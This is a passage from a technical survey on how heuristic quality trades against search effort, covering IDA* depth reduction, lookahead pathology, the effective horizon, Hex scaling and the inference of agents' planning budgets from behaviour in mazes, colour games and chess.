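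Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measures effort in search visits rather than seconds. With a fixed number of visits, a faster computer finishes sooner instead of searching more, and other programs running on the machine don't change the amount of search. Counting visits works well for comparing one program with itself at different budgets, since every visit is then the same kind of work.

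Counting the states searched works less well for comparing two heuristics, which a measure of competence has to do. Suppose an agent with an accurate heuristic finds the route through a maze after searching 7 cells, while an agent using straight-line distance needs 10. If the accurate heuristic took ten times as long per cell, its search would take as long as a straight-line search of 70 cells, so the straight-line agent would find the route first. Measuring effort in seconds accounts for this difference, but seconds also depend on the computer, and energy use depends on the chip. Competence and effort are easiest to separate when both agents spend about the same time on each state.

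### Search inside the heuristic

An agent with a perfect heuristic only has to compare the neighbouring cells, so in the maze a budget of 2 is enough, and more search would not improve its moves. A blind agent depends entirely on its budget and has to examine all ten cells to find the route. Between these extremes, part of the effort may be hidden in the heuristic.

Suppose the agent in the maze works out its accurate values by searching. To compare L1 with R1, it has to find the distance to G from each. Using the straight-line heuristic, it must examine 10 states from L1 and at least 6 from R1. A single search from S with the same heuristic would have found the whole route after 10 states.

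Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, proved that this holds much more widely. Designers often get a heuristic by dropping some of a problem's rules and solving the easier version. If the agent has to solve that version by an inner search with a simpler heuristic, it would do at least as well to use the simpler heuristic directly, apart from ties. Write C* for the cost of the best route, h₂ for the simpler heuristic and h₁ for the better one that comes from the inner search. The proof runs as follows:

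1. Take any state n that a direct search with h₂ must examine. Then c(n) + h₂(n) is less than C*.
2. Suppose the main search with h₁ can skip n. Then there is a state p on the cheapest path to n where c(p) + h₁(p) is at least C*.
3. It follows that the cost of getting from p to n, plus h₂(n), is less than h₁(p).
4. Since h₁(p) is the cost of the best route in the easier problem, the inner search that calculated it had to examine n.

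The inner searches therefore visit every state that the better heuristic removes from the main search. This result does not apply to a heuristic that comes from a formula, such as straight-line distance, or to one from an easier problem that splits into small independent parts. The second kind may still not save time. One such heuristic made the search of a sliding-tile puzzle about six times slower than with the simple heuristic alone, but another saved time on a problem about moving between rooms.

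The theorem counts the effort of solving one problem. An agent that stores its results can reuse them, as the later version of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent does with its corrected estimates, so effort in one search adds to competence in the next. Chess programs do this on a much larger scale. According to Maharaj and colleagues, the network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions learned to predict the evaluation an older formula would give after a moderately deep search.

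*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes networks that reach the level of a human master without searching when they play. The strongest of them learned to imitate the results of another program's searches. Braun's network had a chess rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but its training had used an estimated 100 billion searches. B counts only the search before each move, so all the search used in training falls under competence.

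Some search-like computation may also take place inside the network during play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied Leela's network without its outside search. Cruz replaced part of the network's internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position. On many puzzles, doing this at the squares used by later moves in the solution made the network less likely to choose the right move. Information about the seventh move was faint but detectable, and the network also took account of alternative lines of play. The size of these effects varied greatly with the type of position. Counting the positions examined doesn't measure this internal look-ahead, because the network examines only one position however far ahead it calculates.

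A network's choice of move does not always reflect the result of its look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues similarly describe a network whose middle layers often found the winning move, which the final layer then replaced with a safer one. More look-ahead would help such a network only if it also changed how the final layer chose.

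### Wrong maps

Neither a larger budget nor a better heuristic helps an agent whose map is wrong. Suppose the agent in the maze wrongly believes there is a gap in the wall between L3 and G. With an unlimited budget, it finds a four-step route through the gap and walks to L3, where the wall blocks it. When it searches again, it makes the same plan unless it corrects its map. The 2020 agent avoids this problem because the model gives it the true map.

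Planners that learn their own model of the world have this problem, and more search can make it worse. *HaM-World* (2026) tests such a planner on four control tasks. The planner did best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as looking the usual 6, yet the planner scored higher on only one task and 9% to 86% lower on the other three. Small errors in its predictions had accumulated over the longer horizon.

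How much a model's error matters depends on the decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares models that have the same total error but differ in whether the error affects information the decision depends on. Errors in that information did more harm the further ahead the planner looked. Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model supports planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the two models that predicted the next step most accurately led to worse long-range planning than choosing actions at random.

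People's mental models can also be wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, note that people tend to underestimate inertia. They asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, and assumed that each player acted almost optimally according to a mistaken model of how the craft responds. A program learned this model from the player's actions, and the learned model explained those actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could then infer where the player was trying to go and choose the action that would actually get the craft there.

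Reddy and colleagues assumed nearly optimal planning, so if an agent made mistakes because it didn't search far enough, their method would also attribute those mistakes to a wrong model of the world. They found that observing one task was not enough to infer the agent's model, because any behaviour looks sensible if the agent believes that every action leads straight to the target. Observing several tasks with different targets rules out that belief as an explanation.

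### Mistaken goals and slips

An agent can also plan well toward the wrong goal. In the model of Alanqary and colleagues, the agent's goal has a small probability of changing at each step. The original goal changes to a scrambled version, such as "paer" for "pear", and a scrambled goal changes back to the original. The change affects the agent's behaviour only when it next makes a plan. If the agent is trying to spell "paer", more search or a better heuristic won't help it spell "pear".

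The team distinguished slips from mistaken plans by how long each mistake lasted. Someone who turns back for their keys one step from the door may have left by accident, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to think ahead.

The videos in both experiments included optimal behaviour and slips. The gem maze videos also showed plans that locked the desired gem out of reach and plans that required turning back for a key. The lettered block videos showed misspelled words and plans that buried a block the agent would need later. The videos paused at intervals, and participants chose the goal or goals they thought most likely. Their pay increased with the probability their answers gave to the true goal.

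The full model's correlation with the average human judgment was 0.86 for the blocks, almost the same as in the maze. Its advantage was clearest on misspelled words. After the agent had stacked "paer", the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely than "pear" because they took fewer moves to reach. But the Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans with the blocks, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that these mistakes looked like slips because they took only one or two actions to undo. The model without slips performed worst overall on the blocks.

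The fitted settings roughly indicate what kind of agent the observers had in mind. The same budget settings, r = 2 and q = 0.9, fitted both experiments best and give a mean budget of 18 states. The best search noise was τ = 0.5 in the maze and 0.02 for the blocks. In the model's terms, the experiments differed in competence but not in effort, though only two values of each of these settings were tried. For the blocks, the best probability of a change of goal was 0.2 per step. An agent with that setting would have a scrambled goal about half the time in the long run, which describes videos full of deliberate mistakes more plausibly than it describes how people spell.

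Participants were better at inferring goals than at identifying mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues asked them about the last two videos they saw. Everyone answered correctly when there had been no mistake. When there had been one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but participants correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. The experiments left out other kinds of error that the researchers named, including wrong models of the environment, preferences that change over time, and physical limits on what the agent can do.

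## How far a better heuristic replaces more search

With an accurate heuristic, the agent in the dead-end maze takes the shortest route on a budget of 2 states per search, whereas it needs a budget of 6 with the straight-line heuristic. In larger problems, how much search a better heuristic replaces depends on how fast the search branches, how deep it already goes, and whether the agent needs the best route or just a good one.

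### Fewer steps, not fewer branches

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001) showed in _Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A*_ that a heuristic in effect reduces the depth of a search rather than the number of branches to follow at each step. They studied IDA*, a version of A* that saves memory by following one path at a time. IDA* abandons a path when its estimated total cost f exceeds a limit. If it finds no goal, it raises the limit and starts again.

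Suppose that every state leads to b new ones and every step costs 1, so there are bⁱ states at depth i. When the limit is d, IDA* examines a state at depth i only if its heuristic value is at most d − i. Write P(x) for the share of states with a heuristic value of x or less. The number of states examined is then about

P(d) + b P(d − 1) + b² P(d − 2) + … + bᵈ P(0).

When the search is deep, raising d by one multiplies this sum by about b, whatever the heuristic. A better heuristic divides the sum by a constant, which has the same effect as reducing d by a fixed amount.

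Two heuristics with the same average value can replace very different amounts of search. If the branching factor b is 3 and the heuristic value is 5 almost everywhere, a search to depth 20 takes as much work as a blind search to depth 15, a reduction by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If half the states have a value of 3 and half have a value of 7, the average is still 5, but the reduction falls to a factor of about 53, equivalent to searching 3.6 fewer steps deep. The states with low values cause this loss, because the search cannot rule them out until it is close to the depth limit.

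Edelkamp explains the result in *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis* by changing the weight of each step. If a step from u to v has weight 1 + h(v) − h(u) instead of 1, a blind search with the new weights does the same work as the original heuristic search. In the dead-end maze, a step that seems to lead closer to G has weight 0, and a step that seems to lead away has weight 2. The six-step route has a total weight of 2, so the heuristic reduces the search depth by 4. But the search can reach the whole dead end at a total weight of 0, which is why it explores the dead end first.

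The 15-tile puzzle shows how constant the saving can be. Breyer and Korf (2008), in *Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search*, tried two heuristics on 100,000 random starting positions, using a memory-saving equivalent of A*. One heuristic adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. The other splits the tiles into a group of seven and a group of eight, looks up the fewest moves each group needs when the other tiles don't matter, and adds the two numbers. The searches ran to a fixed depth and ignored the goal:

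| Depth with rows and columns | States examined | Depth with lookup tables | States examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11,529 | 47 | 12,421 |
| 41 | 22,340 | 48 | 22,450 |
| 42 | 41,538 | 49 | 42,448 |
| 43 | 79,335 | 50 | 76,037 |

In every row, the lookup tables let the program search seven moves deeper for about the same work.

Breyer and Korf also tested Korf's formula for how much search a lookup table saves. It predicts that IDA* with a table of s entries examines a fraction (1 + log_b s)/s of the states that a blind search would. For b = 3 and 59,049 entries, this is about one state in 5,400. Doubling the table cuts the search by a further 47%, so search falls almost in proportion to the increase in memory. The formula was accurate for Rubik's cube, but for the 15-tile puzzle it predicted more than twice the actual search until Breyer and Korf allowed for the slower branching of the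 simplified puzzle used to build the table.

A program has to fill the table by searching backwards from the goal, but only once. It can then use the table for every starting position, so the saving is largest for an agent that faces the same kind of problem many times.

### Almost perfect heuristics

Even a heuristic that is never off by more than one step can leave A* with an enormous search. Helmert and Röger (2008) proved this for several standard planning problems in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*. In one of these problems, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps, and the problem has about 10 million states. If every estimate is one step too low, A* must examine 5,046,269 states to be sure it has found a shortest plan. If every estimate is three steps too low, it must examine all but 34 of the states.

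The robot can carry the balls in any order, so an enormous number of states lie on some shortest plan. Each has an f value just below the length of that plan, so A* must examine them all before it can finish. When the task is to move one block from the top of a tower of 15 to the bottom, a heuristic error of one step leaves more than 103 million states to examine.

Earlier theoretical results were more encouraging. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that if the heuristic's error is constant, A*'s work grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. But Pohl assumed one goal and only one path to each state, while in the ball problem, carrying the balls in different orders can lead to the same state. In *On the Value of Good Advice*, Dinh and colleagues (2007) derived limits on A*'s work that depend on the number of solutions at each cost. According to Helmert and Röger, this analysis allows several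 goals but still assumes a single path to each state.

These results concern how much search it takes to guarantee a shortest plan, and a boundedly rational agent doesn't need that guarantee. When Helmert and Röger were writing, two of the best optimal planners could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard versions of the ball problem, while planners that accepted any reasonable plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

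The budgeted agent is also much better off than A* here. If it has no search noise and its estimates are all one step too low, the states with the lowest f are exactly those on shortest plans, so every partial plan it makes starts a shortest plan. It can reach the goal without a detour on a budget of 2, although it never learns that its route was the shortest. Removing the last step of error would save this agent almost no search.

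### Looking H steps ahead

A second line of theory measures the reward an agent loses instead of the states it examines. Suppose an agent considers every sequence of H actions, adds a heuristic estimate of the value of the state where each sequence ends, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. If its model of the world is correct, its loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

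(2γ^H ε + ε_p) / (1 − γ^H).

Here ε is the largest error in any heuristic estimate, and ε_p is the value the agent loses by not finishing its search for the best sequence. The discount factor γ shrinks the heuristic's error because the estimate applies only after H steps. That error counts twice because the agent may overrate a bad sequence and underrate a good one. Dividing by 1 − γ^H accounts for the agent making the same mistake again in later plans.

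The bound is a special case of a theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020). The full theorem adds a term for errors in the agent's model of the world, and looking further ahead does not remove that term.

The table uses γ = 0.9, a finished search (ε_p = 0) and three actions in every state. A leaf is the end of one sequence of actions. The fourth column gives the smallest lookahead depth that gives an agent with the original heuristic a guarantee at least as good as the one from halving ε.

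| H | Bound with ε = 1 | Bound with ε = 0.5 | Depth needed to match it with ε = 1 | Increase in leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 2 | 3 times |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 9 | 81 times |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 15 | 243 times |

With three actions per state, the agent compares 3⁵ = 243 sequences at H = 5 and 19,683 at H = 9, which is 81 times as many. Halving the heuristic's error therefore replaces much more search for an agent that already looks far ahead than for one that looks only one step ahead. The amount of search replaced also depends on the number of actions. With ten actions per state, going from five steps to nine would mean comparing 10,000 times as many sequences.

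An agent with a fixed budget may not be able to finish a deeper search. With ε = 1, deepening the search from H = 5 to H = 9 lowers the bound from 2.9 to 1.3. But if the agent has to skip so many sequences at H = 9 that ε_p reaches 1, the bound returns to 2.9, no better than at H = 5.

All these figures compare guarantees, which cover the worst arrangement of errors that ε allows. Most heuristics do much better. For instance, if every estimate is exactly 1 too high, the agent still ranks its options correctly and loses nothing, even though the bound at H = 1 is 18. A program can also avoid examining most of the leaves, so 81 times as many leaves need not take 81 times as much work.

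### The effective horizon

How far an agent must look also depends on the problem. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured this with a very crude heuristic: from a given state, act at random until the end and count the reward. Their procedure builds up a plan one step at a time:

1. It tries every sequence of k actions from the current state.
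2. After each sequence, it acts at random to the end, repeats this m times, and averages the rewards.
3. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average and moves on to the next state.

With A actions to choose from, this takes A^k × m trial runs per step. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

k + log_A m

for which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It converts the random runs into an equivalent number of steps of exhaustive search. If there are three actions, and one step of lookahead with 81 random runs is enough, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5.

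Random runs count toward the search budget because a heuristic based on them can be right on average and still need many samples. In the dead-end maze, an agent that wanders at random needs an average of 77 moves to reach G from L1 and 65 from R1, so the averages favour the correct branch, unlike the straight-line heuristic. But the length of a single run typically differs from its average by about 65 moves. An agent would need about 160 runs from each side to pick the right branch 95% of the time, while a straight-line search finds the whole route after 10 states.

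Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states for 155 test problems taken from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the best average result if every later move were random. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

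The effective horizon also predicted how long PPO took to learn, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best of four older measures. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. A learner would need about 10²⁵ steps in the worst possible 50-step game, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million in Freeway.

Laidlaw and colleagues then made some of the grid worlds easier by adding small rewards for progress, which in effect builds a heuristic into the problem. The effective horizon predicted less well how much this helped. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another learning algorithm. One of the older measures reached 0.70 for DQN.

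These problems have discrete actions with deterministic results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance by making the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the problems, looking one step ahead using the values of random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible reward. Many others needed two to five steps.

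In many standard tests, a poor heuristic and a short search are enough, and improving either gains little. But the effective horizon cannot be used to predict this, because calculating it generally requires a complete table of the problem's states. It also does not account for generalisation, which means reusing in one state what worked in a similar one.

### Training and search in Hex

The most direct measurement of how far a better heuristic replaces more search comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, had them play each other,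 and calculated ratings from the results. Jones set the top of the rating scale with a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

In the main experiment, the program searched 64 positions per move with every network. Jones then varied this number from 1 to 512 on the 9 × 9 board. Ten times more computation in training replaced about fifteen times more computation during play, until the program searched only one position and relied entirely on its network.

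At that rate, a program with 100 times more training could replace a search of 225 positions with a single evaluation of the board, assuming its network stayed the same size. Replacing a search of 512 positions would take about 200 times more training.

The extra training is worthwhile only if the program will play enough moves, because training happens once but the program searches at every move. If the original training used as much computation as a million moves of play, ten times as much training would use another nine million moves' worth. It would also reduce the computation for each later move by fourteen fifteenths, so it would save as much as it used after about 9.6 million moves.

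Jones had expected play to require much less computation than training and was surprised that computation in one could replace computation in the other so easily. Jones suggested this was because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might come up.

The experiment measured the trade-off in one game with simple rules, on one board size, and only for searches of up to 512 positions. Jones measured computation rather than the accuracy of the heuristic, so the result does not show how much more accurate a network became with ten times more training. The AlphaZero method also trains a network on the results of its own searches, so part of the trade-off is between search during training and search during play.

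A smooth trade-off between heuristic quality and search in one family of programs also does not necessarily hold in every position. Leela, for example, searched Plaskett's puzzle for a long time without solving it.

### Learned heuristics in newer planners

Later systems have used search to compensate for very inaccurate learned heuristics. TD-MPC2, a program that controls simulated robots, looks a few steps ahead in a learned model of the world and then relies on a learned estimate of value. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared these estimates with the rewards that the program's learned policy earned without planning. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

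Lin and colleagues used a version of the lookahead bound to explain that the program still does well on some tasks because planning makes it less dependent on accurate values. But the program performed poorly on many of the humanoid tasks.

They also found that planning can keep the heuristic from improving. The program learns from the states it visits, and the planner chooses those states. Suppose the program overrates a certain end state, but from its usual starting point the planner finds a better one and always goes there. The program never visits the overrated state, so it never corrects the estimate. When it starts somewhere else, the same error can lead it to the wrong end state. A program that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the overrated state early and corrected the error.

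Lin and colleagues changed the training so that the learned policy stayed closer to the actions the planner had taken. This made the values more accurate and greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks, without using more computation. Jones's exchange rate between training and search treats the two as independent, but in a program like this one, more search can change what the program learns in training.

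The rating of Braun's chess network rose by an average of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in search. A player rated 320 points above an opponent would expect to score about 86%. These figures measure the value of search for one trained network, so they don't show how much more training would have had the same effect.

Language models now involve a similar trade-off. In *Generative AI Act II*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a shift since 2024 toward models that use more computation on each answer, sometimes by searching through a tree of lines of reasoning. They hypothesize that training gives a model separate areas of knowledge and that longer reasoning connects them. If they are right, extra reasoning would help most where a model already has the knowledge it needs, and would be a poor substitute for knowledge it lacks.

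### When looking further makes choices worse

In some games, a program that looks further ahead with an imperfect heuristic chooses worse moves. The computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, around 1980, and Judea Pearl later analysed why it happens. So when we trade heuristic quality against search, we can't always assume that more search at least does no harm.

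A simple model shows how it happens. Two players take turns, every position offers two moves, and the game ends in a win or a loss. The player to move is losing in 38% of positions, which keeps the share the same at every depth. The heuristic judges any position correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The agent has one winning move and one losing move, and it judges each by looking a certain number of moves beyond it:

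| Moves searched beyond each option | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 75% |

A position is lost if both of the available moves leave the opponent winning. To recognise this by looking one move ahead, the agent has to judge both resulting positions correctly, which it does only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Looking further ahead repeats the problem at every other level, and the levels in between don't correct enough errors to make up for it. With ten available moves instead of two, the agent would judge all the resulting positions correctly only 35% of the time.

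Most real games differ from this model in two ways. Positions near the end of a game are often easier to judge, so the estimates improve as the program looks further ahead. In the model, looking two moves further neither helps nor hurts if the error rate at the deeper positions is about 7% instead of 10%, and it helps if the rate is lower. Nearby positions in a real game also tend to have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) cites several studies that found this similarity is why the pathology does not occur in real games.

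In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that looking further ahead sometimes made choices worse in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-tile puzzle. They concluded that this effect, called lookahead pathology, is more common than researchers had thought. It can also occur in artificial games with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search.

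The 8-tile puzzle has no opponent, so the cause there must be different. The cause may be that the agent picks the lowest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose one route costs 10 and another costs 12, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. An agent that compares one estimate for each route chooses correctly 75% of the time. Now suppose it looks one step further and finds one continuation of the first route but eight of the second, all with a true total cost of 12. At least one of the eight estimates is almost certain to be too low, so the second route nearly always seems to cost 9, and the agent chooses correctly only about half the time.

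A consistent heuristic prevents this kind of error, because looking further never lowers a route's estimate or raises it above the true cost. In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Luštrek (2005) found that consistency prevented the pathology more effectively than the other properties he examined. But consistency does not guarantee better choices at every depth. If the estimates for two routes start at 6 and 7, the agent correctly prefers the first. If looking a step further raises the first estimate to 9 and leaves the second at 7, the agent switches to the worse route, even though both estimates are still too low and the first has become more accurate.

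Other evidence on the heuristic is mixed. According to *Thinking Too Much*, Sadikov and Bratko found that the pathology disappeared in the 8-tile puzzle with pessimistic heuristics, which overestimate the remaining cost and so are not admissible. The paper adds that none of these results carries over well to pathfinding on maps, where the pathology is a practical problem for programs that plan as they move.

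In the dead-end maze, where the heuristic is consistent, a slightly larger budget instead hurts the agent by making it commit to a longer plan. Its first move is equally wrong at budgets of 2, 3 and 4, so at that point an agent that took one step at a time would be no worse off with a budget of 3 or 4 than with 2.

An agent could avoid the pathology by using the best lookahead depth for each situation, if it knew what that depth was. In the path-finding studies, the most successful approach was to work out the best depth in advance for each pair of start and goal states, which is not always practical.

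## Telling low competence from low effort in observed behaviour

In the maze with the dead end, an agent with an accurate heuristic and a budget of 3 takes the same six steps to G as an agent that uses straight-line distance and a budget of 10. Someone who saw only the moves could guess where both agents were going, but couldn't tell which had the better heuristic and which searched more. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to infer the goal, the heuristic and the budget from a single sequence of actions.

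### Planners, rewards and simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the most general argument that actions cannot settle such questions. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The heuristic and the search budget are both part of the planner. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so the only task left is to split it into a planner and a reward function.

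If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any policy. For example, the agent with straight-line distance and a budget of 3 moves back and forth in the left branch forever. At least five explanations fit this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Searches three cells at a time, using straight-line distance | 1 for reaching G |
| Ignores the reward and always moves back and forth | None |
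| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every move the agent actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every move the agent actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Searches three cells at a time, but treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards | −1 for reaching G |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate, because either the planner or the reward contains all the detail of the behaviour and the other is trivial. We would normally dismiss such explanations by preferring simple ones. But they argue that this doesn't work, taking the complexity of an explanation to be the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out:

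1. A program that writes out a planner and a reward needs only a little more code to run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that writes out the policy needs only a little more code to produce any of the degenerate explanations.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
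4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.
5. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so a sensible explanation is more complex than a degenerate one.
6. An observer who prefers simple explanations will therefore favour the degenerate ones, and cannot tell a sensible reward from its opposite.

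The first four steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly, although someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. The fifth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail is needed to describe human error. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently.

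Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help either, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. The argument also applies to thinking times. A state can include a clock reading, and a pause can count as an action, so timed behaviour has degenerate explanations too.

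All these explanations predict the same actions, but they imply different ways to help the agent. A helper who accepted the last row of the table would keep the agent away from G, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

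People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation.

An observer might also examine the agent's internal decision procedure. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging his hand from the odds, or she may want him to win and be judging it from his confidence. Both explanations fit the call, but reading her decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what the symbols in the procedure stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

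Most replies assume a particular kind of planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent balances reward against randomness in a known way and so follows a Boltzmann policy. The observer can then recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. With enough experts, one of its methods can identify both the reward and the discount factors, though in practice other solutions also fit because the method matches the experts' behaviour only approximately.

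*More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the limit on an agent's memory while the agent acts, but the observer has to know how the world works and what form the memory limit takes. Evans and colleagues assume a list of possible biases and false beliefs, and even then a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions, and derive bounds on what an observer can infer from its past behaviour about its actions in new environments.

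Modelling the planner as a budgeted search agent is an assumption of the same kind. It rules out planners that ignore or reverse their rewards. But the two agents that take the same six steps to G are both budgeted search agents, so the assumption does not separate low competence from low effort. SIPS avoided the problem by fixing the heuristic and the budget settings in advance and inferring only the goal, which made it less accurate when those settings were wrong.

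### Adding up over possible budgets

Jacob and colleagues, whose two mazes have the same values but differ in how hard they are to search, also built a model that infers budgets from behaviour. They call it a latent inference budget model, where "latent" means that the observer cannot see the budget. Each group of agents i has its own distribution of budgets, and an agent draws a new budget B for every action. The model chooses the rewards R and the budget distributions that make the following sum over all observed actions as large as possible:

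Σ log [ Σ P(B | i) P(a | s, R, B) ],

where the inner sum runs over the possible budgets.

Suppose a group searches 10 positions half the time and 100 positions the other half. If a move has a probability of 0.2 after the short search and 0.6 after the long one, its overall probability is 0.4. Giving the long search a weight of 0.9 raises this to 0.56. When a group often makes moves that the model finds only after a long search, the fitted weights shift toward larger budgets.

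Calculating the inner sum requires working out what the agent would do at every budget. Many searches are anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer after every step and reach the next answer by continuing from the last. With such an algorithm, a single search of 100 steps gives the answers for every budget from 1 to 100. Running a separate search for each budget would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps.

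Jacob and colleagues tested the model on mazes, descriptions of colours, and chess. The table shows how often each method predicted the agent's next move or, for the colours, which colour a speaker had in mind:

| Task and grouping | No search | Same search for everyone | Rival model | Latent budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, by agent | 5% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, by players' skill | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
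| Colours, by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, by player's rating | 42.06% | 43.64% | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess, by opponent's rating | 42.06% | 43.64% | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess, by time limit | 42.06% | 43.64% | 43.61% | 44.15% |

For the maze and colour tasks, the competing model is a Boltzmann model. For chess, the competing model keeps the amount of search fixed and varies how closely the search follows the moves people usually make.

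### Mazes and colours

The maze agents were simulated planners that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Each maze had five exits with different rewards, and the model had to infer both the rewards and the lookahead depths. It recovered the depths almost perfectly, but the Boltzmann model's β did not differ significantly between the five agents.

The test favoured the model, because the data came from the kind of agent it assumed and it was given the formula for the agents' heuristic, apart from the rewards. The rival models also seem to have fitted badly. An agent in the maze can move in at most four directions, so random guessing would be right at least 25% of the time, but the Boltzmann model was right only 20% of the time. Jacob and colleagues attribute their own model's errors to the rewards it inferred. The agents also chose their moves partly at random, so even a perfect model would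 have made some errors. The experiment shows that a model can recover how far agents look ahead when it is given the form of their heuristic.

The colour experiment used data from people playing 46,994 rounds across 948 games. In each round, a speaker saw three colours, one marked as the target, and described the target so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero describes the colour literally, while one with a budget of one considers how a literal-minded listener would respond.

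For example, suppose the target is a bluish purple and one of the other colours is a purer purple. A literal listener picks the target half the time after hearing "purple" and 90% of the time after hearing "blue". If these are the only two words available, a speaker who reasons for one round says "blue" with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

All the models predicted the target about equally well, since even a literal listener can usually work out which of three colours a description fits. But going by the inferred budgets, the weakest players appeared to speak only literally, while the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. When the team grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, this reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds. The Boltzmann model's settings showed no such clear pattern.

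The measure of skill was how often a speaker and listener won together, so a good listener could make a speaker look skilled. The model also used the same network for every player to represent the literal meanings of colour words. If weaker players had a poorer sense of which words fit which colours, this could have shown up in the model as a lack of reasoning.

### One judge for every chess player

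The same difficulty affects the chess experiment more seriously. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about six million moves from the website Lichess. One part of the network proposed moves and another judged positions. They held both parts fixed and fitted only the budgets, using 50,000 other moves by players rated 800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. Jacob and colleagues concluded that stronger players rely more on search.

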